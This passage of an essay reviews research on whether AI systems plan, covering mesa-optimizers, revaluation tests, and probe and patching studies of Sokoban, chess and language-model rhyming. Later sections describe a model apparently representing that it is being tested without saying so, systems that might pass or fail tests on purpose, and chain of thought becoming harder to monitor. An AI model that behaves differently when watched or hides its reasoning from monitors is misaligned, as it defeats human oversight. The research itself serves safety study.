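On the architectural view, a system must contain the right kind of process. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective function it explicitly represents. The paper stresses that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour. By this definition, Block's table is not an optimizer, however good its outputs are.

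Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a neural network that becomes an optimizer during training. Training searches through possible settings of the network's internal numbers for ones that do well on the developers' objective. The resulting network might itself search through possible actions, using an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this objective from the network's "behavioural objective", the one an observer would infer from its actions.

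This definition excludes some systems that plan. Suppose a machine has to throw a ball onto a target at the same height, at distance d. If it throws at speed v, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the ball will land on the target when the angle θ satisfies

sin 2θ = gd/v².

The machine can solve this equation and throw. It meets Carlsmith's definition because it uses a model of how throws lead to landings and chooses a throw for its predicted result. But it never generates several throws and compares them. Something similar may happen inside a neural network, where researchers have found signs of planning without any search procedure that a programmer would recognise.

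The definition also includes systems that don't plan in Carlsmith's sense. A spelling corrector may search a dictionary for the word that differs from the typed one by the fewest letters. Its search has an explicit objective, but it doesn't predict what will happen when someone reads the corrected word. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly worried about systems that push the world towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they acknowledged that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for this.

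### A causal definition

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) take a position between the two, defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would choose different prices if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider. An observer who considers only what a system actually does might mistake the rock for an agent, and Kenton and colleagues regard this as a flaw in Orseau and co-authors' approach.

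Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can try to go left or right, but there is ice on the ground, so it moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are therefore

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
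- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

The mouse should go right. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips the opposite way three-quarters of the time instead of one-quarter, it should aim left to end up on the right. A mouse that has only learned to head for the smell of cheese will get this wrong. Changing the effect of an action can therefore reveal a difference that an observer would never see by watching the mouse on the original ice.

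Experiments like this can also help to identify the goal. If the mouse responds to changes in the ice, it might care about the cheese or about being on the right-hand square. To find out which, the experimenter can break the connection between the mouse's position and its chance of getting cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

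The definition is broader than agentic planning, because it allows a system to discover a change by trial and error. The mouse may slip on the new ice hundreds of times before its behaviour settles. A cached policy that gets more training can adapt in this way without forecasting anything. Kenton and colleagues say an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. They likewise consider most policies learned by reinforcement learning not to be agents once training is over, though the training process is one.

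An explanation of a system's behaviour can reasonably include the process that created it. But predicting what a deployed system will do in an unprecedented situation requires knowing whether it can adapt to that situation without further training.

### The revaluation test

The revaluation test addresses this by changing what an action leads to, letting the system learn of the change, and checking whether its choice changes without retraining. Suppose that during training, door L led to a prize worth 10 and door R to one worth 4. A planner and a system with a cached policy both choose L. Then someone removes the prize behind L and shows both systems the empty room without letting them go through the door. The planner predicts 0 from L and 4 from R, so it switches to R on its next choice. The system with the cached policy still chooses L, because it has not yet chosen L and received nothing.

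The next choice is the important one, because further experience would correct the cached policy too. Many reinforcement learning systems store a value Q for each action and adjust it after each reward r by the rule

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, each fruitless visit reduces the stored value of L by a tenth. After n visits it is 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 4 when n = 9. The system therefore goes through the wrong door nine times before it switches. An observer who arrived later would see both systems choosing R and might conclude that they worked in the same way.

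The test comes from research on animal learning. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. They then made some of the rats ill after eating that food, away from the lever, so that they no longer wanted it. When these rats got the lever back, they pressed it less than the other rats did, even though they had never experienced a bad result from pressing it. The lever delivered nothing during this test, so the rats seemed to be using what they already knew about the food that pressing used to bring. In a follow-up experiment, Adams found that this depended on the amount of training. Rats that had been rewarded for 100 presses cut back, but rats that had been rewarded for 500 went on pressing, apparently because the action had become a habit.

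The example of the rat that walks six steps to the lever doesn't show whether the rat is after the food or has a habit of going to the lever whenever the note sounds. Either would get it there from any distance, but only a rat that was after the food would stop going when the food became worthless.

A system that can plan may still fail the revaluation test because it has not detected that the room is empty, or because getting the prizes was never its goal. If the system is a language model, testers can check for the first problem by asking it what is behind each door before it chooses. A system can also pass without planning if its training included many similar changes and rewarded a rule such as "avoid doors to empty rooms".

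A lookup table with an entry for every possible arrangement of prizes would also pass, but such a table soon becomes too large to be practical. With ten doors and ten possible prizes behind each, it needs 10¹⁰ entries, while a planner only needs to store ten numbers and find the largest. If the tester picks arrangements at random and the system has limited memory, consistent success is strong evidence that the system is working out its choice from the prizes. The evidence is stronger if the tester also changes where the doors lead, as with the mouse on the ice.

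Language models make the test easier to run. Kenton and colleagues point out that humans can learn about a change through ordinary language, and AI agents now can too. A tester can describe the change in a prompt without altering the model's weights.

### Measurements on language models

The study by Everitt and colleagues is closer to Soares's idea of wanting than to the revaluation test. Besides the measuring task, they asked language models to build two towers as equal in height as possible. In one version, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupted the reports on the state of the blocks. Some models, including GPT-4o, could build a requested tower almost perfectly but did no better than the others when they also had to work out the arrangement. In another test, a tower collapsed partway through, and the model could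 either rebuild it or give up.

The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the tasks, which suggests that how fully a model uses its abilities is a fairly stable trait. Prompts had only a moderate effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. These tests can show that a model persists despite obstacles, but not whether it predicted what persisting would achieve. Everitt and colleagues mention devaluation, the method used in the rat experiments, as one way psychologists assess goal-directedness in people, but they did not use it in their own tests.

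In a February 2026 study, Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour and also examined its internals. They gave the model a full view of 300 grids, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and let it try each one ten times. About 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against the model relying on habits tied to particular layouts, such as usually heading for one corner.

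Some of the grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model could see that the key was useless, but it still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The result resembles a mixture of planning and habit, because the model usually ignored the key once there was nothing to unlock, but not as reliably as a pure planner would. However, this is not a strict revaluation test, because the model had not first practised with a useful key in the same grid.

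To look for plans inside the model, Arghal and colleagues trained a small program called a probe to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. The probe output all ten predictions at once, so the later ones could not be based on the earlier ones. They recorded the activity before and after the model reasoned in writing about its next move.

| What the probe had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
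|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

After the model had reasoned, probes predicted its next move better from its activity, but predicted the longer route worse. A larger probe did not do consistently better, which suggests that the probe was reading information from the model rather than solving the maze itself. However, random guessing is easy to beat. People and programs crossing a grid often make several moves in the same direction, so a probe could beat chance on five moves by identifying the next one and repeating it. The results are good evidence that the model's activity contains information about upcoming moves, but weaker evidence that it represents a whole route.

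### Is there an objective answer?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behaviour nor internals can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. Besides their objection about rival descriptions of a goal, they argue that behavioural measures are hard to apply when several agents influence one another. Suppose two mice can smell the same cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that walks away may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse's best move depends on which it is. An observer trying to measure either mouse's goal has to model what each believes about the other, and the number of possibilities quickly becomes unmanageable.

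Examining a system's internal structure doesn't avoid the difficulty, because two systems can pursue the same goal by completely different mechanisms. To illustrate, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained another program to identify which task a network had learned from its internal numbers, and it did no better than chance. They also point out that a goal may depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse might be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow.

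The experiment is weak evidence about planners. The networks sorted data points into categories and did not act on anything, so it is doubtful that they had goals. The raw numbers may also contain information that this one method failed to read. Arghal and co-authors instead read a running model's activity, a method that has had more success.

The philosophical argument is more persuasive, but it applies more to what a system's goal is than to whether the system planned a particular choice. Whether a system switches from L to R after learning that L is empty does not depend on the observer's opinion. The observer does choose which changes to try, and Kenton and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their classification depends on which variables the researcher includes. But each further change can rule out a possible goal. If the mouse ignores yellow plastic and goes after white cheese, it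 was not simply looking for something yellow. Such experiments may never single out one exact description of the goal, but they can narrow the possibilities enough to support a prediction.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe AI systems in realistic simulations, without first deciding whether the systems have goals. They cite Dickinson and another psychologist, Cecilia Heyes, who held that only strict laboratory conditions can show whether an animal acts intentionally, since an animal's approach to food could have other explanations. A realistic simulation would also provide that control if the experimenters changed the results of the system's actions.

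### Predicting behaviour in new situations

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* points out that arguments about AI risk are predictions about how behaviour in training will carry over to deployment. A system's internals would hardly matter for these predictions if developers could test it in every relevant situation, but they can't safely give a powerful system a real chance to take over to see what it does. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with the wrong goals might behave well in a test, or fail it on purpose, because that served those goals.

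An example from Hubinger and colleagues shows what knowledge of the internals could add. They imagine training a system to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. The system might learn to look for doors or for red things, and both would produce the same behaviour in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the door-seeking version would go to a door and the red-seeking version to a red object. Both versions might be excellent planners, and both might pass a revaluation test in which the experimenters moved the red doors. An engineer who found that the system rated squares by their redness could predict the mistake before the system encountered a blue door.

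Such a prediction depends on evidence that the system uses what the engineer found, because a probe can pick up information that plays no part in a system's choices. The engineer could check with an internal version of the revaluation test, altering the system's internal rating so that blue squares score highest and seeing whether the system heads for them.

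## Planning in systems with no built-in search

A chess engine's code contains lines that generate moves and compare the resulting positions, so its planning is easy to find. A neural network has no such lines and instead multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same from one input to the next. It is not obvious where a fixed computation like this could evaluate one possible future and then another.

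But a fixed mechanism can still work something out afresh. A pocket calculator's circuits never change, yet nobody stored the answer to 3,719 × 482 in them. What varies in a network is its activations, the intermediate results for a particular input. Each layer computes new activations from those of the layer before:

h₁ = f₁(x), h₂ = f₂(h₁), …, h_L = f_L(h_{L−1}).

Here x is the input, L is the number of layers, and the functions f are fixed. If x is the map of a maze, h₁ might mark the squares one move from the exit, h₂ the squares two moves away, and so on until the marks reach the robot. The number of layers limits how far the marks can spread in one pass. A recurrent network gets more steps by running the same layers repeatedly and keeping the results in memory, and a language model gets more by taking the words it has already generated as input.

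So planning could take place in the activations even if nobody programmed it. Whether it does is a question about each particular network.

### One maze, four arrangements

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. Each branch leads to a second fork, which makes four routes: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. The exit is at the end of right-left, and the other three are dead ends. The robot could choose its first move, a right turn, in any of four ways.

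The designers may have built a search into the program. In that case, the program lists the four routes, uses the map to find where each one ends, scores the exit 1 and the dead ends 0, and picks right-left. A chess engine's tree search works like this on a much larger scale.

A network may instead have learned to search. It receives the map as a grid of numbers. One layer marks the exit, the next labels the second fork on the right "left from here", and the next labels the robot's own square "right from here". Nobody programmed these steps. Training kept the weights that produced them because the steps led to the exit in many different mazes.

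A third possibility is a cached policy. Someone runs the search program on this maze many times and trains a network to copy its answers. The network learns a rule that amounts to "at this fork, turn right". A planner produced the rule, but the network applies it without tracing any route.

Finally, the robot may be running a language model that plans in writing. Before moving, it writes that both routes on the left are dead ends, that the exit is to the left of the second fork on the right, and that it should therefore turn right. Each word comes from a fixed computation, but later words can depend on conclusions in earlier ones. AI companies call this text a chain of thought.

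All four robots turn right. The exit then moves to the end of the left-right path, and each robot gets the new map. The search program turns left, and so does the network with a learned search, because its marks now spread from a different place. The robot with the cached policy still turns right. The language model turns left if its text reflects the new map and determines the move, which is not guaranteed.

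Real systems often combine these arrangements. AlphaGo, for instance, paired its policy network with a tree search. A network trained on millions of mazes might use a learned search for unusual ones and a stored rule for the rest.

### Information about the future is not yet a plan

Researchers usually look for a plan inside a network with a probe, a small program like the one Arghal and co-authors trained to read upcoming moves from a language model's activations. Success with a probe is easy to overinterpret, because behavior can be predictable without being planned. For example, a physicist who knows the position and speed of a rolling ball can predict where it will be in a second. Likewise, the activations of a robot that always hugs the left-hand wall contain enough information to predict its next five moves.

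Editing what the probe reads can show whether the network uses that information, but not whether it compared several futures, because a network can represent and rely on a single future move without comparing it with alternatives.

### Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable. This makes it a good test of looking ahead.

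In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban. The training was "model-free", meaning the network got no model of the game and no code for simulating moves. It saw the board, chose actions and received rewards. It had three layers and ran them three times before every move.

Guez and colleagues tested whether the network behaved like a planner. They expected a planner to handle new layouts, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to compute. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels it had not seen before. A network designed to simulate future moves solved 84%, and one modeled on a standard planning algorithm solved 56%. The network also solved considerably more levels when it ran for longer before its first move.

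The high score is not strong evidence of planning, because an ordinary network without the repeated layers solved 96%. The benefit from extra time is stronger evidence, since a stored rule would give the same answer with or without it. A later replication, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then grew for hard levels but shrank for medium ones. Perhaps the network was learning to solve medium levels without the extra time.

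*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of a network of the same design. It counts the network as planning only if the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

To find the plans, they guessed at what the network might represent about each square of the board. One guess was the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, if at all. Another was the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer, so a probe could try to read both facts from those 32 numbers alone. The probe computes a score for each possible answer k (up, down, left, right or never),

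score_k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of 32 numbers and w_k is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that answer. The highest score wins. Probes on the network's memory did far better than probes on the raw picture of the board, so the network had worked out something that the picture did not directly show. Drawn as arrows on the board, the answers mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

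The routes developed as the network ran. Some grew forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and several grew at once. In one example, the network marked an obvious route for a box, then switched to a longer one when it turned out to be blocked. In another, it reassigned the boxes to different targets. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five turns, giving the network 15 extra runs through its layers, the marked routes came to match the player's later moves more closely.

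Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. Adding w_k to g raises the score for answer k by w_k · w_k, which is always positive, so it pushes the network's memory towards that answer. They built 200 levels with a short path and a long path to the boxes, where the player normally took the short one. They pushed the squares on the short path towards "never" and the first square of the long path towards the direction leading onto it. In another 200 levels, they did the same with short and long routes for a box. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with vectors from untrained probes.

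| Layer edited | Player takes the long path | Same, untrained probe | Box takes the long route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the player's path varied widely among the untrained probes, so those averages are rough, but the trained probes' advantage is still large. It also matters that the researchers marked only one square of the new route. In the examples they show, the network filled in the rest.

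Evidence from training supports the same conclusion. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The probes could read routes well in the same copies that benefited from extra thinking time.

This is the best evidence so far that a network with no built-in search can represent possible futures and act on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists of examples in which the network replaces a bad route with a better one. The network might have learned only a rule for redrawing routes that run into walls, though a rule that keeps redrawing a route until it reaches a target does much of what a planner does. The network also redrew its routes when the researchers made walls appear and disappear during play, which is close to passing a revaluation test. By Carlsmith's "close enough" standard, the network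 should count as a planner within Sokoban.

The result does not necessarily extend to other networks. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a network without the repeated layers and from a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an arbitrary network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. Short-sighted moves have unusually severe consequences in Sokoban, which may make planning more useful there than in other environments.

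### Chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. The network can also play alone, using the board position to assign a probability to each legal move in a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examines this network without the tree search.

The researchers chose tactical puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves. A classic example is the smothered mate. White gives up the queen next to the black king, a black rook has to capture it, and a white knight then delivers checkmate on the f7 square. The queen move looks like a blunder to anyone who overlooks the knight move.

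Leela's network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so Jenner and colleagues could use activation patching to test which squares mattered. For the smothered mate, they would run the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, such as one where a black piece guards f7 and the trick fails. They would then run the puzzle again with one square's activations replaced by those from the altered position, and measure how far the log-odds of the queen move fall. The log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the move, so a fall from 90% to 50% is a drop of log 9 − log 1 ≈ 2.2.

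Patching most squares had little effect, but patching the squares where later moves in the line would land had an unusually large one. Jenner and colleagues also found parts of the network that carry information between the squares of earlier and later moves, and disabling them worsened the network's choice of first move. In positions with a single best line, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Together, the probe and patching results show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. The probe's accuracy alone might mean only that good positions for a tactic are easy to recognise.

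Jenner and colleagues did not claim to have found search. They followed one line of play at a time, did not test whether the network compares several, and could not describe its algorithm. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined whether the network considers more than one line. Cruz found that it could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and found evidence that it considers several possible sequences of moves, though how much it did so varied greatly between positions. If that is right, Leela's network comes closer to comparing possible futures, but only in some positions.

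A network can also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network finds the right move partway through its layers but outputs another. Repeating Jenner and colleagues' analyses on these puzzles suggested that look-ahead still worked, but that learned priors (general tendencies from training) outweighed it. For example, a strong tendency to keep the queen could override a correctly foreseen checkmate. Carlsmith's argument requires behaviour driven by planning, so an engineer who finds look-ahead in a network has to check, case by case, that it determines the output.

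Also in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million chess games. Stockfish, an engine that relies on tree search, had scored the moves. The transformer learned to predict those scores and played the legal move with the highest predicted score. Without any search in its code, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

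This is at least partly the result of past search compressed into a cached policy, since everything the network learned came from Stockfish's calculations. But the network may also look ahead as it plays. "Without search" describes the code, and Leela's network shows that code without search can still produce look-ahead. A rating measures how well a network plays, not whether it looks ahead or relies on a cached policy. In 2019, Guez and colleagues had already asked what to say about a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and whether a definition of planning should exclude it.

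The answer may depend on what else could change. If someone altered how knights move, a programmer could enter the new rule into Stockfish and its search would use it immediately. Neither Leela's network nor the transformer could take the new rule into account without further training, because their only input is the board. Both might still be planning in ordinary chess, but nobody could update their model of the game by telling them a new rule. A language model can be given new information more easily, which is one reason signs of planning matter more in language models.

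### Rhymes

A language model produces one word, or part of a word, at a time. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and co-authors at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model can still plan beyond the next word, using a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit".

Researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed it, the model ended the line with a different rhyme, such as "habit". When they inserted another word in its place, the model wrote a line that led up to that word in 70% of 25 poems. These results suggest planning because a model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line would not need to represent it before the first word, and changing that representation would not alter the words in between.

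A larger model gave a similar result by a different method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of language models at Anthropic to translate activations into English and back. The first model receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for keeping the average error

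‖h − R(z)‖²

small, where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of the information in it.

When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the "grab it" line, the description of its activations at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's activations at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the next line ended in "mouse" or "house", about equally often, instead of "rabbit".

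The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, including one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may mainly act in a different layer, that it may be spread over several words, or that the rebuilt activation may have been too inaccurate. The result is good evidence that the model used a representation of the rhyme, but it is less clear that the researchers had identified the whole plan.

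In both studies, the model represented a future word, and that word shaped the words before it. Whether this is agentic planning depends on what the model was selecting for. It seems to have picked an ending that would rhyme and make sense, then found words that led there, which is a small version of working backwards from San Francisco to buying a ticket. But it was selecting for a feature of its own text. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it chose "rabbit" because of what would happen once somebody read the poem. The business plan in Carlsmith's example also wasn't chosen for what would happen as a result.

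Another case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows that an observer can predict what a model will do even when the model may not have planned it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the model began writing in it. They also suggested that the model had treated the user as a native speaker of that language. The cause was faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. The descriptions made the switch predictable, but there is no sign that the model chose Russian for the results it would bring.

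### Does the written reasoning contain the plan?

If a language model plans in its chain of thought, people can read the plan, which would make this the easiest of the four arrangements to inspect. But reading the plan helps only if the text determines the output. In the maze, a model might select a right turn before writing anything and then write a justification. A tester could check for this by editing the text to place the exit on the left. If the robot still turns right, the written plan did not determine its move.

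Arghal and colleagues' maze experiments give mixed evidence. Their probe predicted the model's next move better than chance even before the model had reasoned in writing, so the model may have already begun choosing. The probe did much better afterwards, which suggests that the written reasoning helped the model choose. The model's internal representation of the maze also became harder to decode, with a probe identifying about 75% of the squares correctly before the reasoning and about 60% afterwards. Arghal and colleagues think the activations shift from representing the surroundings to selecting the next action. Alternatively, the model may no longer need to hold the whole map because the relevant parts are now in its text.

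Interventions on the language model were less successful than those on the Sokoban or chess systems. Inserting activations from a maze with the player or the goal somewhere else had no effect when the change was limited to a single layer and to the positions where the probes had decoded the map. The probes therefore show that future moves can be decoded from a language model's activations, but not yet that the model uses this information.

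*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that language models do some of their reasoning without writing it down. Gurnee and colleagues identified a small set of internal patterns in Anthropic's Claude models, each linked to a word that the model is in a position to say but may not. Claude can report these patterns when asked what it is thinking about, and can change them on request. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the patterns emerged during training without anyone designing them. By measuring and altering them, Gurnee and colleagues found reasoning steps that did not appear in the output.

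The written reasoning is still useful. A long plan with many dependent steps is hard to fit into one pass through a network, so a model may need to write some of its reasoning down to solve a difficult problem. But that need shrinks as models get better at reasoning without writing. Lindsey (2026) reported in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A harmless-looking chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence about a 2026 model's plans than it was about its predecessors'.

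Some of what a model leaves unwritten is relevant to safety. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Opus 4.6 before its release, their descriptions sometimes indicated that the model thought it was being tested, although it had not said so. Nobody can check this against the model's beliefs, but the signs appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. A model that represents being tested could behave differently as a result, and someone who read only its chain of thought would not see why.

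### How far to trust a translated plan

Tools that turn activations into text could in principle reveal plans of this kind, but their mistakes matter a great deal for plans. Nothing in the training of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translators requires the descriptions to be true. Some information is also lost, since the rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The descriptions include false details too, and may name a king whom a text about a historical dynasty never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

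For many purposes, a translation only needs to get the theme right. An auditor checking whether a model is thinking about tests at all can tolerate a wrong detail. Details matter more in a plan, because "turn left at the second fork" and "turn right at the second fork" have the same theme. It is safest to treat a translated plan as a hypothesis, which the auditor can test by editing the plan and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted, as in the experiment with the mouse.

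Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. In the December update, Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its activity into text was turning out to be easier.

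## What counts as a model of the world

Carlsmith's definition requires a planner to act on the basis of a model of the world, but the model can take any form. Researchers use "world model" for very different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes learned simulators and video generators, and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. If an implicit model were enough, anything that behaved reliably would meet the requirement, and it would exclude nothing. The requirement should therefore depend on what the model lets a system do.

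### Simulators, MuZero and implicit models

A simulator takes a state of the world and an action and returns the next state. A planner can feed that state back in with another action, and so work out where a sequence of actions would lead without taking any of them. A chess engine uses the rules of chess as its simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to simulate seven kinds of environment in which AI agents work. An agent could use such a simulator to see what a command would probably do before running it.

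A cached policy gives a system one response to each situation, but no way to find out where a different response would lead. A planner with a simulator can evaluate actions it has never tried, for any objective that concerns the states in the simulator. For example, a robot could use the same simulator of a building to find the exit or a charging point.

MuZero's model leaves more out. MuZero converts the game screen into a list of numbers, z. For each action a that it considers, it calculates

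(z′, u) = g(z, a) and (π, v) = f(z′),

where z′ is the next list of numbers, u the immediate reward, π a set of promising next moves and v an estimate of how well the game will go from there. As *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains, training adjusts the model solely to get the rewards, moves and estimates right. Nothing rewards it for keeping track of scenery that never affects the score.

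MuZero can still compare sequences of moves that it has never played, which a stored rule can't do. But its model may be of little use for a new objective. If MuZero was trained to score points in a game, for example, its model might have discarded the information that distinguishes between rooms that don't affect the score, and MuZero would need that information if its new objective were to visit every room.

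*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) recommends a similar standard for models that predict the results of actions in text. It argues that a predicted state should lead an agent to act as it would in the real state, and that how closely the wording matches is a poor guide to whether it will. For example, a predicted web page could get every advertisement wrong and still be good enough for buying a train ticket.

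A network can also store knowledge of cause and effect throughout its weights, with no separate part that predicts the next state, as do the networks that play Sokoban and chess without a built-in search. When the Sokoban network redraws a box's route around a wall, it uses something like the knowledge that boxes can't pass through walls. This lets it solve layouts it has never seen. But an engineer can't easily extract that knowledge and use it to simulate what happens next for another purpose.

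Carlsmith counts all of these as models if the system uses them to choose what to do. A language model might be able to explain what would happen if someone switched it off, yet never take this into account when it writes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes to separate having a world model from acting on it, by building a system that uses a detailed model to answer questions but has no goals.

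### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claimed that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity steady despite disturbances. If the title were right, a system could not control anything well without a model of it. People still cite the paper's theorem as showing this. For example, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) grants that effective regulation requires an internal model and says that a thermostat contains one.

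Conant and Ashby's proof covers only some good regulators, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Suppose a regulator has to keep a shower at 40°C and can see exactly how warm the incoming water is. When the water arrives cold, either of two identical heaters will bring it to the right temperature. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between the heaters does a perfect job, but its action doesn't depend only on the state of the water. Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as "unnecessarily complex".

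Without the coin toss, the regulator takes exactly one action for each state of the water. Conant and Ashby count this mapping from states to actions as the regulator's model. Richens and Everitt (2024) object in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the mapping could be trivial. If one heater setting worked for all incoming water, the simplest regulator would always use that setting, and this would also count as a model. A "model" in this sense can be just a cached policy that doesn't predict what an action would lead to.

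Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement that doesn't require the regulator to observe everything. They prove that whenever an agent keeps things within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment, which it updates as information comes in. An observer might, for example, treat a thermostat's "on" state as a belief that the room is cool. But the observer supplies part of this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. Allowing such interpretations makes the replacement more general than the original, but also means it can't be used to distinguish planners from thermostats.

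### Agents that cope with change

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind considered a more demanding kind of success, adapting to changes in the environment. They proved that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model represents what would happen if someone intervened, as well as what tends to occur together. For example, infections and fevers occur together, but curing an infection ends the fever, while a drug that lowers the fever may leave the infection untouched.

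Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to learn its effects. To make good decisions on this ward, and on any ward with a different treatment, the doctor has to know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

The proof recovers this knowledge from the agent's decisions. In a simplified version, one treatment gives 80% of patients a fever and another makes fever impossible. The doctor knows that a share q of the patients had the first treatment and the rest had the second, and has to guess whether a randomly chosen patient has a fever. The chance of a fever is 0.8q, so the doctor should guess "fever" only when 0.8q > 0.5, which means q > 0.625. An observer who sees the guess change at q = 0.625 can calculate the first treatment's fever rate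 as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 without asking the doctor. If the doctor sometimes decides badly, the estimate becomes less accurate, and its error grows in proportion to the doctor's losses as long as they are small.

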